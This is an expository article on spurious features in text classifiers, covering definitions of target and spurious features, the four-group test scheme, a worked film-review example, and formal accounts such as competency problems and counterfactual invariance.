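# Spurious features as label-irrelevant properties of text: definitions, datasets and tests for classifiers

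## Text classifiers and the cues they can learn

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, labels incoming mail "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, which usually contain regularities that the people who collected them did not intend. A classifier can therefore give right answers for a wrong reason. It may respond to a name, or to the length of a text, only because that property happened to occur with one label in the examples. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature. "Cue" is a looser term for any surface property of a text that a classifier could use, whether or not it should.

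### Three tasks

Much of the research on spurious features uses the same three tasks. One is sentiment classification, where the label shows whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. For example, "The plot drags, but I would happily watch it again" is positive. The labels often come from star ratings. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) labelled Kindle reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative, then gave each sentence its review's label. When they checked 500 sentences by hand, 484 of the labels were right.

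Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a comment is so rude or abusive that it might drive people out of a discussion. "Nobody asked you, you clown" is toxic. The correct label is what most human raters thought of the comment. For one set of Wikipedia comments, each rated by up to ten people, Wang and Culotta counted comments with a score of 0.7 or more as toxic and those with 0.5 or less as non-toxic.

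Natural language inference (NLI) uses pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, define the task by asking whether a person given the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For example, the premise "A woman is repairing a bicycle in her garage" entails "Somebody is working on a bicycle", contradicts "The garage is empty", and is neutral toward "The bicycle belongs to her son". SNLI, a widely used dataset, contains 570,000 such pairs. Its premises come from image captions. Paid workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, and their habits left traces in the wording.

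### Making a classifier

One simple kind of classifier only counts words. It gives every word w a weight θ_w, and if x_w is the number of times the word occurs in a text, the probability of the label "positive" is

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ θ_w x_w)).

Training a linear bag-of-words classifier means choosing word weights that make the errors on the labelled examples as small as possible. The model ignores word order, but anyone can read from its weights which words push a text towards which label.

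Most current classifiers start instead from a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has already learned general regularities of language from large amounts of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning turns this model into a classifier, usually by adding an output layer on top of the network's summary of the text and training the new layer and the old weights together on labelled examples. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed that one additional output layer was enough to adapt the model to a wide range of tasks, and BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT still appear in most experiments on cues. Fine-tuning is also quick. In the experiments in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026), the models typically reached their best validation score within the first pass through the data.

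Prompting does not change the model's weights. The user writes an instruction that names the possible labels and asks a large language model to pick one, either with no examples (zero-shot) or with a few labelled examples in the instruction (few-shot). Prompting and fine-tuning score about equally well on sentiment. Valdes Gonzalez measured them by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives each label the same weight. On long film reviews from IMDB, fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 94.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a few examples scored 96.5. On the short phrases of the SST-2 dataset, fine-tuned BERT and the same prompted Claude model both scored 94.4, while GPT-4o without examples scored 87.0. Results for newer systems are similar. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) tested recent systems without task-specific training on ten emotion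 datasets. The best three scored on average about one point below a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, a difference too small to measure reliably with their test sets.

A fine-tuned classifier has learned its task from a dataset in which researchers can count cues. A prompted model relies on patterns it learned from pre-training text, which outsiders generally cannot inspect. For this reason, Piccolo and colleagues call their systems zero-shot only with respect to the task and the datasets. This difference in access is probably one reason so much of the evidence concerns fine-tuned models.

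### Training and test distributions

To find out how well a classifier works, researchers train it on one part of the labelled data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on the rest, the test set. If they split the data at random, both sets follow the same distribution, so each combination of text and label is as likely to appear in one as in the other. Researchers call such a test set i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed", and call a test out-of-distribution when its data differ systematically from the training data.

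Standard training minimises the average error over the pooled training examples. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) state in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that this approach assumes identical training and test distributions. If that assumption holds, all regularities in the training data also hold in the test data, and a classifier gains from using any of them, sensible or not.

In practice, the assumption often fails. When Piccolo and colleagues took models fine-tuned on one emotion dataset and tested them on others with the same four labels, one type of model lost 16.3 points on average and another lost 9.5. We would expect such losses if the models had learned cues specific to their own dataset, but the losses do not prove that they did, because emotion datasets also differ in their sources, annotation guidelines and label frequencies.

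### A director's name

Wang and Culotta give an example of a cue that predicts the label but is irrelevant to it. In film reviews, the word "Spielberg" goes with positive labels because many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews. Wang and Culotta trained a word-counting classifier on review sentences, and it gave "spielberg" a high positive weight, as it did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". It gave the name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal a larger negative weight than "failure".

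Substituting one word for another separates the two kinds of word. The data contain the phrases "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and "it works under the direction of kevin", and both are positive, so the name makes no difference to the label. But "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, while "it's rare to see a movie that" comes from a negative one. Wang and Culotta call a word's link with the label genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. Their two annotators agreed on 96 percent of the words they sorted this way.

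Knowing who directed a film can help someone guess the verdict of a review they haven't read. But the label depends on what the reviewer wrote, so the director's name adds no information about the label for someone who has read the review.

Relying on these names as cues hurts a classifier on negative sentences that mention Spielberg and positive ones that mention Seagal. Wang and Culotta removed suspected spurious words from the classifier step by step. Performance rose by up to 20 percent on the IMDB sentences where the cue misleads and fell by about as much on those where it helps. The second group was larger, so the overall score fell, which on its own would favor keeping the cue.

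The same mechanism does more harm in toxicity detection. Names of ethnic groups occur often in toxic comments because the groups are targets of harassment. A classifier that learns to treat these names as a sign of toxicity can flag harmless comments about the groups.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped cases like these, which had gone by various names for years, under the term "shortcut". Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new images of the same sort, but it did no better than guessing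 once location no longer went with category.

At least three rules fit those training images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People expect shape to be the rule, but nothing in the images marks it as the intended one. All three rules pass an i.i.d. test, so it cannot tell them apart. An out-of-distribution test can, but only if it breaks the right regularity. For example, varying the size of the objects exposes a rule that counts pixels but not one based on location. Whether people identify a rule as a shortcut therefore depends on which changes they test.

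Geirhos and colleagues cite, as one example from language, a dataset of arguments on which BERT could beat chance by detecting the word "not". Later authors use "shortcut" and "spurious feature" almost interchangeably, but Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that "spurious" tends to refer to accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model learns easily. Much confusion comes from failing to separate this property of the data from the property of the model.

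### Association and reliance

An association is a statistical link between a feature and a label in a dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write it as P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), which means that the label y is more or less common among texts with the property a than among texts in general. It can be established by counting, without training a model. Reliance means that a trained classifier's predictions depend on the feature, and establishing it requires examining the classifier.

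A pattern can be associated with a label in the training data without a classifier relying on it. The clearest evidence comes from two models trained on the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava collected ten surface patterns associated with a label in MNLI, a large NLI dataset. They edited texts to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. One of the three on which they differed combines a word such as "there" or "is" in the premise with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis. In the data, this pattern multiplies the odds of "contradiction" by 5.4. Removing it lowered BERT's probability for that label by about 7 percentage points, whereas RoBERTa's shift was under 3 points and indistinguishable from zero. An edit often removed several patterns at once,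 so the individual figures may overstate the effect of each pattern.

The training method also affects how much a classifier relies on a cue. Grunenwald and colleagues kept a pre-trained network fixed and trained only a final layer on top of it. They used two batches of data in which an artificial cue agreed with the label at different rates, for instance 70 percent of the time in one and 90 percent in the other. Standard training pooled the batches, while the alternative penalised the layer for using anything whose link with the label varied between them. On test data with the cue reversed, the alternative scored higher in all nine experiments, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On ordinary test data it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower, because the cue it had given up still works there.

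A classifier can also rely little on an association that is strong enough to solve much of a task. Srikanth and Rudinger trained a RoBERTa model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it found the right label 70 percent of the time, where guessing would give about a third. To test whether a model that sees both sentences ignores the premise, they took examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had solved and rewrote the premises so that the right label changed. The full model was right on 76 to 90 percent of the rewritten examples for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42 percent for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Their conclusion that such models mostly use the premise is fair for this model and these data, but *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covers more tasks and datasets, reports that full-input models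 may still rely on cues in one part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

In the opposite case, a cue appears in very few texts but the classifier relies on it heavily. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews, one name in positive reviews and another in negative ones, and trained the language model GPT-2 on them. Only 0.3 percent of the training reviews carried a planted name. At test time they swapped names within otherwise identical reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 percent with the original actor to 54 percent with the "negative" one, and on negative reviews from 70 to 33 percent with the "positive" one. Since only the name had changed, the drop directly shows that the model relied on it. When 1 percent of the training reviews carried a planted name, the model misclassified every review containing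 the name that had been paired with the opposite label in training.

Researchers use four kinds of evidence to study the two facts. Dataset statistics measure only the association between cue and label. In controlled training, experimenters build the training data themselves, so they know exactly how often cue and label coincide, and then test what the model has learned. Challenge sets contain texts in which a suspected cue points to the wrong label. In counterfactual tests, researchers edit a single text and compare the model's predictions before and after the edit.

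## Spurious and target features as yes-or-no functions of a text

To count how often a cue occurs with a label, researchers must decide whether the cue is present in each text. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, treat a feature as a function that returns yes or no for each text. One function represents the property that determines the label, and another represents the cue. Together they divide texts into four groups, and a classifier's errors in each group show which feature it relies on. Several other studies use the same scheme under different names.

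### The definitions

Let X be the set of all texts, and let S be the set of all pairs (x, y) of a text x and its correct label y, which is either 0 or 1. A training set D is a sample from S. A feature is a function from X to {0,1} that equals 1 if the text has a certain property and 0 if it does not.

A feature t is a target feature if there is some function f from {0,1} to {0,1} such that

f(t(x)) = y for every (x, y) in S.

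The value of t for a text therefore determines its correct label. The function f is needed because a feature may be the opposite of the label. For example, "expresses an unfavourable opinion" is 1 exactly when the label "positive" is 0, so f swaps the two values. Lovering and colleagues invert such features beforehand, so that t(x) = y for every text.

A feature s is spurious if it is not a target feature, so a single exception anywhere in S makes it spurious. "Mentions Spielberg" is a spurious feature of film reviews because some negative reviews mention him. "Has an even number of letters" is also spurious, though it is of no practical concern. In their description of the setting, Lovering and colleagues add that s often occurs with t in the training data. This co-occurrence makes a spurious feature a potential problem, but it is not part of the formal definition.

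The definition presupposes that each text has one correct label. If S contained the same comment once as toxic and once as non-toxic, no function of the text could return both labels, so there would be no target feature. Real datasets contain such conflicts as well as mistakes, like the few wrong labels that Wang and Culotta found when checking by hand. S is therefore best understood as the texts with the labels they should have, which may differ from the labels in the file.

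The definition also covers only tasks with two labels, because f has only two possible values. NLI has three labels, but *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) merged "contradiction" and "neutral" into "non-entailment" for its test set, partly because the distinction was often unclear in its examples.

### Four groups of texts

Lovering and colleagues took many of their examples from grammar, where the label is whether a sentence is acceptable. In one task, the sentences use the verb "to wound" in the present tense, t is "the verb agrees with its subject", and s is "the noun just before the verb is singular".

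| Group | t | s | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | The piano teachers of the lawyers wounds the handyman. |
| s-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| t-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | The piano teachers of the lawyers wound the handyman. |

The first three sentences are theirs, and adding an "s" to "lawyer" in the first one produces the fourth.

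The s-only rate is the share of training examples that belong to the s-only group:

s-only rate = |D_s-only| / |D|.

The s-only rate measures how much evidence the training data contain against using s, because each text it counts combines the spurious feature with the label 0. The denominator is the whole training set, so the rate can be very low for a rare cue even if the cue often fails. McCoy and colleagues searched the MNLI training data for pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and found 2,158 that were entailments and 261 that were not. The cue therefore fails in about 11 percent of the pairs that have it, but the s-only rate is below 0.1 percent because MNLI has hundreds of thousands of training pairs.

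The s-only error is the share of s-only texts that a classifier gets wrong. The both, neither and t-only errors are defined in the same way. The overall error is the average of the four, weighted by group size, so a classifier can get every s-only text wrong and still have a low overall error if the test set contains few of them.

The s-only error is evidence of reliance on s only to the extent that it exceeds the neither error, since both groups have the label 0 and differ in s. For example, a classifier that answers 1 to every text uses no feature, yet it gets all the texts in both groups wrong.

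A high t-only error is more ambiguous, because the model may be unable to detect t, or it may detect t without connecting it to the label. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) make this point in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, a forerunner of this work. They reported accuracy on the same four groups but called the features "weak" and "strong", avoiding the word "spurious" so as not to imply anything about causes. They also suggest that users should look at the s-only group if they want to stop a classifier from linking a protected attribute to a label, and at the t-only group if they hope that a model has learned a deeper feature.

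### Words, lengths and overlap

Many surface properties can be written as yes-or-no questions about a text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ask whether a sentence contains "the", begins with "the", has "the" before "a", is longer than a given number of words, or is in title case. A short program can answer any of these questions. Ravuru and Srivastava write their surface patterns as executable expressions.

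A list of words becomes a single feature if the function returns 1 whenever a text contains at least one of them. Lovering and colleagues use such features and point out that the words in NLI hypotheses that predict the label, such as "no" and "sleeping", could be combined this way even though their meanings are unrelated. But an error rate for the combined feature does not show which of the words a classifier responds to.

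Length needs a threshold to become a yes-or-no feature. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, divide reviews into those above and below a fixed length. For NLI, they avoid an arbitrary cut-off by checking whether the hypothesis is longer than the premise.

McCoy and colleagues count a pair of sentences as having word overlap if all words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, in any order. The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" has word overlap with both the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the premise "The actor was paid by the judge". Only the first premise entails the hypothesis, so the second pair is s-only. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) count a pair as high-overlap if more than 80 percent of the hypothesis words are in the premise.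 If seven of eight hypothesis words appear in the premise, the pair has the feature under this rule but not under the stricter one, so two studies of "word overlap" may sort the same pair into different groups.

Some features in these studies contrast two properties, so 0 means that a text has the second property, not just that it lacks the first. Si and colleagues, for example, compare reviews that end in an exclamation mark with reviews that end in a full stop. A review that ends in a question mark has no value on this feature, so the scheme works only for a set X that excludes such reviews.

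### Tone, topic and matters of degree

Other properties have no word or count that marks them. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, argue that research had concentrated on cues that are unrealistically easy to see, such as a particular word or punctuation mark added to the start or end of a text, and they constructed subtler ones. In one dataset, each text begins with where it was written, and the cue is whether that place is a country or a city. The place names in the test texts do not occur in the training texts, so a list of words from the training data could not define the feature. For tone, they had the language model Llama2-70b rewrite reviews in formal or casual language, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. For topic, they took reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth and added a passage about either its smell or its appearance.

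These features still have clear yes-or-no values, but only because the experimenters chose the values before producing the text. Classifiers can learn such features. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on restaurant and business reviews in which formal language went with high ratings. Its accuracy was 61 percent on test reviews with the same link and 42 percent on test reviews with the link reversed. Rewriting the reviews to change their tone may have changed other properties too, so some of the drop could have other causes.

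If a text wasn't written specifically to have or lack a feature, someone has to judge whether the feature is there. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the feature in plain language, for example "discusses the U.S. Election", and use a language model to judge whether the description is true of a text. The value is again 0 or 1. Their example "Is Georgia a swinging state this year?" gets the value 1 although it contains neither "election" nor "U.S.", so a search for those words would miss it. The drawback is that the value depends on the model and on the wording of the description, and a wrong judgement puts the text in the wrong group.

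Graded properties raise a further difficulty because most texts lie somewhere in the middle. A 2026 research post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, handles this by using only the extremes. It defines 37 features, each by a written description of two opposite values. For example, a passage that is "dense with numbers" is full of exact figures and dates, while its opposite has only vague words such as "many". A passage with two or three figures belongs to neither class. One language model wrote passages to fit the descriptions, and another checked them. Results from such data show how classifiers treat clear cases, but it is uncertain how far they carry over to ordinary writing. The post's biggest stated concern is how its passages were generated.

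The label can also be a matter of degree. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues added the word "honestly" to reviews with a probability that rose from 0 percent for one-star reviews to 100 percent for five-star reviews. The presence of the word is a yes-or-no feature, but the rating has five values, so no yes-or-no feature could be a target feature for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 film reviews. The target feature t is "expresses a favourable opinion" and the spurious feature s is "mentions Spielberg". The set has 400 favourable reviews that mention him (both), 400 unfavourable reviews that do not (neither), and 200 unfavourable reviews that do (s-only). Every favourable review mentions him, so the t-only group is empty. The s-only rate is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

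A classifier that follows s calls a review positive whenever it mentions Spielberg. It is right on the 400 both and the 400 neither reviews and wrong on the other 200, so it scores 80 percent. Of the 600 reviews that mention him, 400 are positive:

P(y = 1 | s = 1) = 400/600 = 2/3.

Among all 1,000 reviews the share is 0.4, so the name is clearly associated with the positive label.

Now suppose the test set contains equal numbers of reviews from all four groups. The table compares three rules a classifier might have learned. The third, "t and s together", labels a review positive only if it is favourable and mentions Spielberg.

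| Rule | both | neither | s-only | t-only | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow s | right | right | wrong | wrong | 80% | 50% |
| Follow t | right | right | right | right | 100% | 100% |
| t and s together | right | right | right | wrong | 100% | 75% |

The rule "t and s together" fits the training data perfectly, because every positive review in the data mentions Spielberg. Its s-only error is also zero, so a classifier can pass the s-only test and still depend on the name. Distinguishing such a classifier from one that uses t alone requires t-only texts, which here are favourable reviews of other directors' films.

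A rule built from s and t must give a yes-or-no answer for each of the four groups, so there are 16 possible rules. If the training data contain only texts with both features and texts with neither, two of the answers are fixed and four rules fit: "follow s", "follow t", "t and s", and "t or s". Adding s-only texts rules out "follow s" and "t or s". Adding t-only texts as well leaves only "follow t".

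The same example shows why s-only texts cannot remove an association on their own. Lovering and colleagues began their experiments with equal numbers of both and neither texts and varied the s-only rate from 0 to 0.5. If s-only texts make up a share p of the training set and the rest is evenly split, "follow s" has an accuracy of 1 − p, and

P(y = 1 | s = 1) = (1 − p) / (1 + p).

With p = 0.2 this gives the 2/3 above. With p = 0.5, "follow s" is right only half the time, and only a third of the texts with s have the label 1. But only a quarter of all texts have that label, so s still makes it more likely. As long as there are no t-only texts, every text without s has the label 0.

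Trained models behave in ways that fit "t and s together". Jha and colleagues used sequences of numbers in which the weak feature was the presence of the number 2. For the two strong features that were hardest to detect, as s-only examples were added, the models eventually reached perfect accuracy on every group except t-only, where accuracy never became high. Jha and colleagues suggest that the models had begun to use the strong feature in some cases while still applying the rule "no 2, so answer 0". Lovering and colleagues report that in their own number task, all models came to detect t in texts with both features, but not in t-only texts.

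This failure is common but not universal. In *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, models trained on three of the four groups classified the missing fourth group by the intended feature in 69 percent of 663 feature pairs. Most failures occurred in pairs where the model picked up the unintended feature much more readily than the intended one.

A third feature can also produce a low s-only error. Of the 261 MNLI pairs that have full word overlap but are not entailments, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could classify these 133 pairs correctly by learning that such a negation indicates contradiction, while still predicting entailment from word overlap everywhere else.

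Reporting the groups separately also matters. Si and colleagues test models on a balanced mix of texts on which two features disagree, or in the terms used here, half s-only and half t-only. A classifier that used "t and s together" would be right on the s-only texts and wrong on the t-only texts, so its average would be 50 percent, the same as for a classifier that guesses.

Texts with t only are often hard to get, although one extra letter is enough for the agreement sentences. For word overlap in NLI, Jha and colleagues note that templates can easily produce s-only pairs, but people probably have to write entailments without shared words. In some tasks it may be impossible to express the target feature without any of the words that usually go with it. For this reason, Lovering and colleagues assume that s occurs alone in the training data but t does not, and their tests on English sentences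 contain no t-only texts either. A perfect score on those tests is good evidence that a model has stopped following s alone, but the model could be following t or requiring both t and s.

### The target feature is the label rule

If both labels occur in S, the function f can only keep the value of t or reverse it, so a target feature is either the rule that assigns the correct labels or its exact opposite. Saying that the classifier follows t therefore means that it is right on every text in S. No finite test can establish this, although tests can rule out particular alternatives, such as that the classifier follows s.

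Researchers therefore do not need a separate way of detecting t to form the four groups, because a text with s and the label 0 is s-only, and a text with the label 1 but without s is t-only. Ravuru and Srivastava form their groups this way, by crossing each surface pattern with the label.

But the definition does not specify what a classifier should look for. In grammar, linguistic theory describes t independently of the label, for example as agreement between subject and verb. Lovering and colleagues chose grammatical tasks partly because such a description helps them measure how easily a model can detect t compared with s. For sentiment, it is hard to describe t except as "a reader would judge the opinion favourable", which only restates the label.

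### Spuriousness depends on S

Whether a feature is spurious depends on which texts belong to S. The feature "the verb agrees with the noun just before it" is a target feature if S contains only simple sentences such as "The girls are playing", because that noun is always the subject. The same feature is spurious if S also includes sentences like the one about the piano teachers of the lawyer.

Likewise, if a training sample D contains only texts with both features or neither, then s(x) = y for every text in D, and s passes the target test on D just as t does. The feature s is spurious because S contains s-only or t-only texts outside D. As with the pictures of stars and moons, the labels in D alone do not determine which of the two features a learning algorithm picks up.

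Si and colleagues give an example in which even a person could not tell which feature is the intended one. All texts with the label 1 are positive film reviews, and all texts with the label 0 are negative restaurant reviews. The task might be to recognise the sentiment or the topic, so they name the features h₁ and h₂ rather than calling either one spurious. A user who wants to sort reviews by topic would regard sentiment as the spurious feature. Whether a feature is spurious therefore always depends on the task, which someone has to choose before counting or training begins.

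### Spurious features that matter to the label

"Not a target feature" is a much weaker condition than "irrelevant to the label". Wang and Culotta count the word "masterpiece" as a genuine sign of a positive review, but it is spurious under the definition of Lovering and colleagues because a reviewer can write "hardly a masterpiece".

Joshi and colleagues use the word "not" as an example. The hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word affects the label, unlike a director's name. But "contains 'not'" is not a target feature for contradiction, because a hypothesis such as "The garage is empty" can contradict a premise without the word, and "The shop is not open" contains it but follows from "The shop is closed".

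So a classifier that ignored "not" would be a bad one. The s-only error is still useful here because it shows whether a classifier treats "not" alone as sufficient for "contradiction". But even a classifier that makes no errors must change some answers when someone deletes "not", and in that sense it relies on a spurious feature. Joshi and colleagues argue that dependence on such a feature is a fault only when the model ignores the other words that, together with it, determine the label. They place negation words and word overlap, two of the most studied cues in NLI, in this class.

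## What it means for a feature to be irrelevant to the label

Under the basic definition, both a director's name and the word "not" are spurious, although a good classifier should ignore only the name. Researchers disagree about which stricter condition should separate the two.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found three uses of "spurious correlation" in research on language. Some authors mean a correlation with no apparent reason, such as that between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. Others mean a correlation that fails in new contexts, and a third group counts every correlation between a single word and a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky object that "no apparent reason" is partly subjective, since some people would call "not" a genuine sign of contradiction. The definition based on new contexts leaves open how strong the effect has to be.

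Formal accounts are meant to replace these judgements with exact conditions. One condition depends only on label frequencies, another on whether editing a feature would change the label, and a third on how often the edit would change it. Five features illustrate the differences: the mark "!!" that experimenters added to NLI hypotheses, a director's name in a film review, the word "amazing" in a review, the word "not", and word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis.

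### Uniform label probabilities

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the assumption that in language understanding no single feature should carry information about the label. They represent a text as a list of yes-or-no features x₁, x₂, and so on, most of them the presence of a particular word. They call a two-label task a competency problem if

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

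With three labels, as in NLI, the value is 1/3. Any correlation between a single feature and the label violates this condition, so Gardner and colleagues regard all such correlations as spurious.

They argue that what a word says about a review depends on its context. A review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a reviewer can also write "far from amazing", or "amazing that anyone paid for this". A competent speaker knows this and does not judge a review by the word alone. The correlation between "amazing" and the positive label therefore reflects how often reviewers use the word in each context, and it would weaken if they became more sarcastic. Since meaning depends on how words combine, a dataset that tests understanding should not let a model succeed by using words one at a time.

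Many researchers already accept this for NLI, where the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis should not reveal how the hypothesis relates to an unseen premise. The claim is more surprising for sentiment. Gardner and colleagues concede that using "amazing" as a cue is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews, and that it is a distraction only for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their condition is therefore best read as a standard for tests of competence. Anyone can check it by counting, and Gardner and colleagues derive a statistical test for datasets from it.

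The condition depends on what counts as a single feature. Gardner and colleagues mostly use words and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky show that the argument from context also applies to pairs of words. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the condition. A model could still memorise the pairs, and it would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Pairs would therefore have to count as spurious too, and then triples. If no combination up to the length of the longest text were allowed to predict the label, a model would have nothing left to learn.

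Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether a model should have no such expectations. Texts leave much unstated, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without any would understand less. By the same reasoning, it is sensible to expect a review containing "amazing" to be positive until the context suggests otherwise.

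The condition applies equally to "!!", the director's name, "amazing" and "not", as long as each is correlated with a label. The word-based version does not cover word overlap, because that is a relation between two sentences, although Gardner and colleagues allow that one might want to control for more complex features as well.

In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein uses the sentence "the pizza was amazing" to describe two intuitive differences between words that this equal treatment misses. First, it is easy to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but hard to imagine one who uses "amazing" as a criticism. Second, replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The second difference is causal, and label frequencies alone do not reveal it.

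### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the causal idea as a condition on a classifier f. Let Z be some information that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

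f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from cases that have probability zero. For example, a sentiment classifier that is invariant to the type of cuisine gives "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same prediction. Z need not be a word. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to models that score chatbot answers, with the length of the answer as Z.

The definition concerns predictions, but whether invariance is desirable depends on the label. Eisenstein applies the same condition to the label, so a feature is label-irrelevant if changing it alone never changes the correct label. "!!" at the end of an NLI hypothesis meets this condition, and a director's name does in nearly all reviews. The words "amazing" and "not" do not meet it, and neither does word overlap.

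The word "never" makes the definition strict. Joshi and colleagues give the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where a different title could well change the sentiment. Changing a director's name in a comparison can have the same effect, so in practice "label-irrelevant" has to mean that the feature rarely affects the label.

### Whether the text causes the label

Nobody can observe the review that the same person would have written if the film had belonged to another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for a consequence of invariance that researchers can measure in ordinary data. They found that an invariant classifier's predictions are statistically independent of Z, but the form of independence depends on how the data arose.

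Suppose first that the label causes the text. A critic decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, and Z is the film's genre. Suppose also that 80 percent of romantic comedy reviews are positive, but only 40 percent of horror reviews are. A perfect classifier predicts "positive" twice as often for romantic comedies, so its predictions depend on genre overall. Among reviews with the same label, however, its predictions are the same for both genres. The right condition is therefore independence given the label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. With equal numbers of reviews from each genre, a classifier forced to predict "positive" equally often for both would misclassify at least a fifth of the reviews.

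Now suppose that the text causes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it is helpful. Here Z is the reviewer's sentiment. Veitch and colleagues imagine that books get more favourable reviews than other products and that book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily. Sentiment then correlates with helpfulness because both depend on the type of product. If informative reviews are equally common among favourable and unfavourable ones, the predictions of a classifier that uses only how informative a review is will be independent of sentiment overall, written f(X) ⊥ Z.

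The same classifier fails the condition of independence given the label. A book review may have many votes just because book buyers vote readily, whereas a clothing review with as many votes probably got them because it is informative. Among reviews with many votes, the clothing reviews are therefore more informative on average, and also less favourable. Penalising any link between prediction and sentiment within this group would discourage the classifier from correctly identifying informative reviews.

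In another case, the text causes the label but the correlation comes from how someone selected the data. The condition is again independence given the label, provided that sentiment gives no information about helpfulness beyond this accidental correlation.

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the choice of condition matters by training BERT with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one experiment, they predicted the score of Amazon clothing reviews after planting an artificial cue in some of them by changing common words such as "the" to strings such as "thexxxxx". They assumed that the label causes the text in this case. When they switched the cue at test time, the share of changed predictions fell to 1.4 percent with the penalty for dependence given the label, and to 2.8 percent at best with the penalty for overall dependence.

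In another experiment, the model predicted whether a product belonged to the category "Clothing" and was tested by swapping favourable and unfavourable adjectives. A product's category affects what people write about it, so here too the label causes the text. The penalty for overall dependence made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

It is often debatable whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues treat a star rating as the cause of the review, while Eisenstein treats the text as the cause of the sentiment label. He notes that both views can be reasonable, because a writer may have the label in mind and an annotator has to read the text to determine it. In MNLI, the label more clearly causes the text, since workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label.

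The causal direction may also matter less for other training methods. Grunenwald and colleagues found that penalising links that vary between batches of data had an advantage whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text. However, they kept the classes balanced, and their argument for the case where the label causes the text requires stable class proportions.

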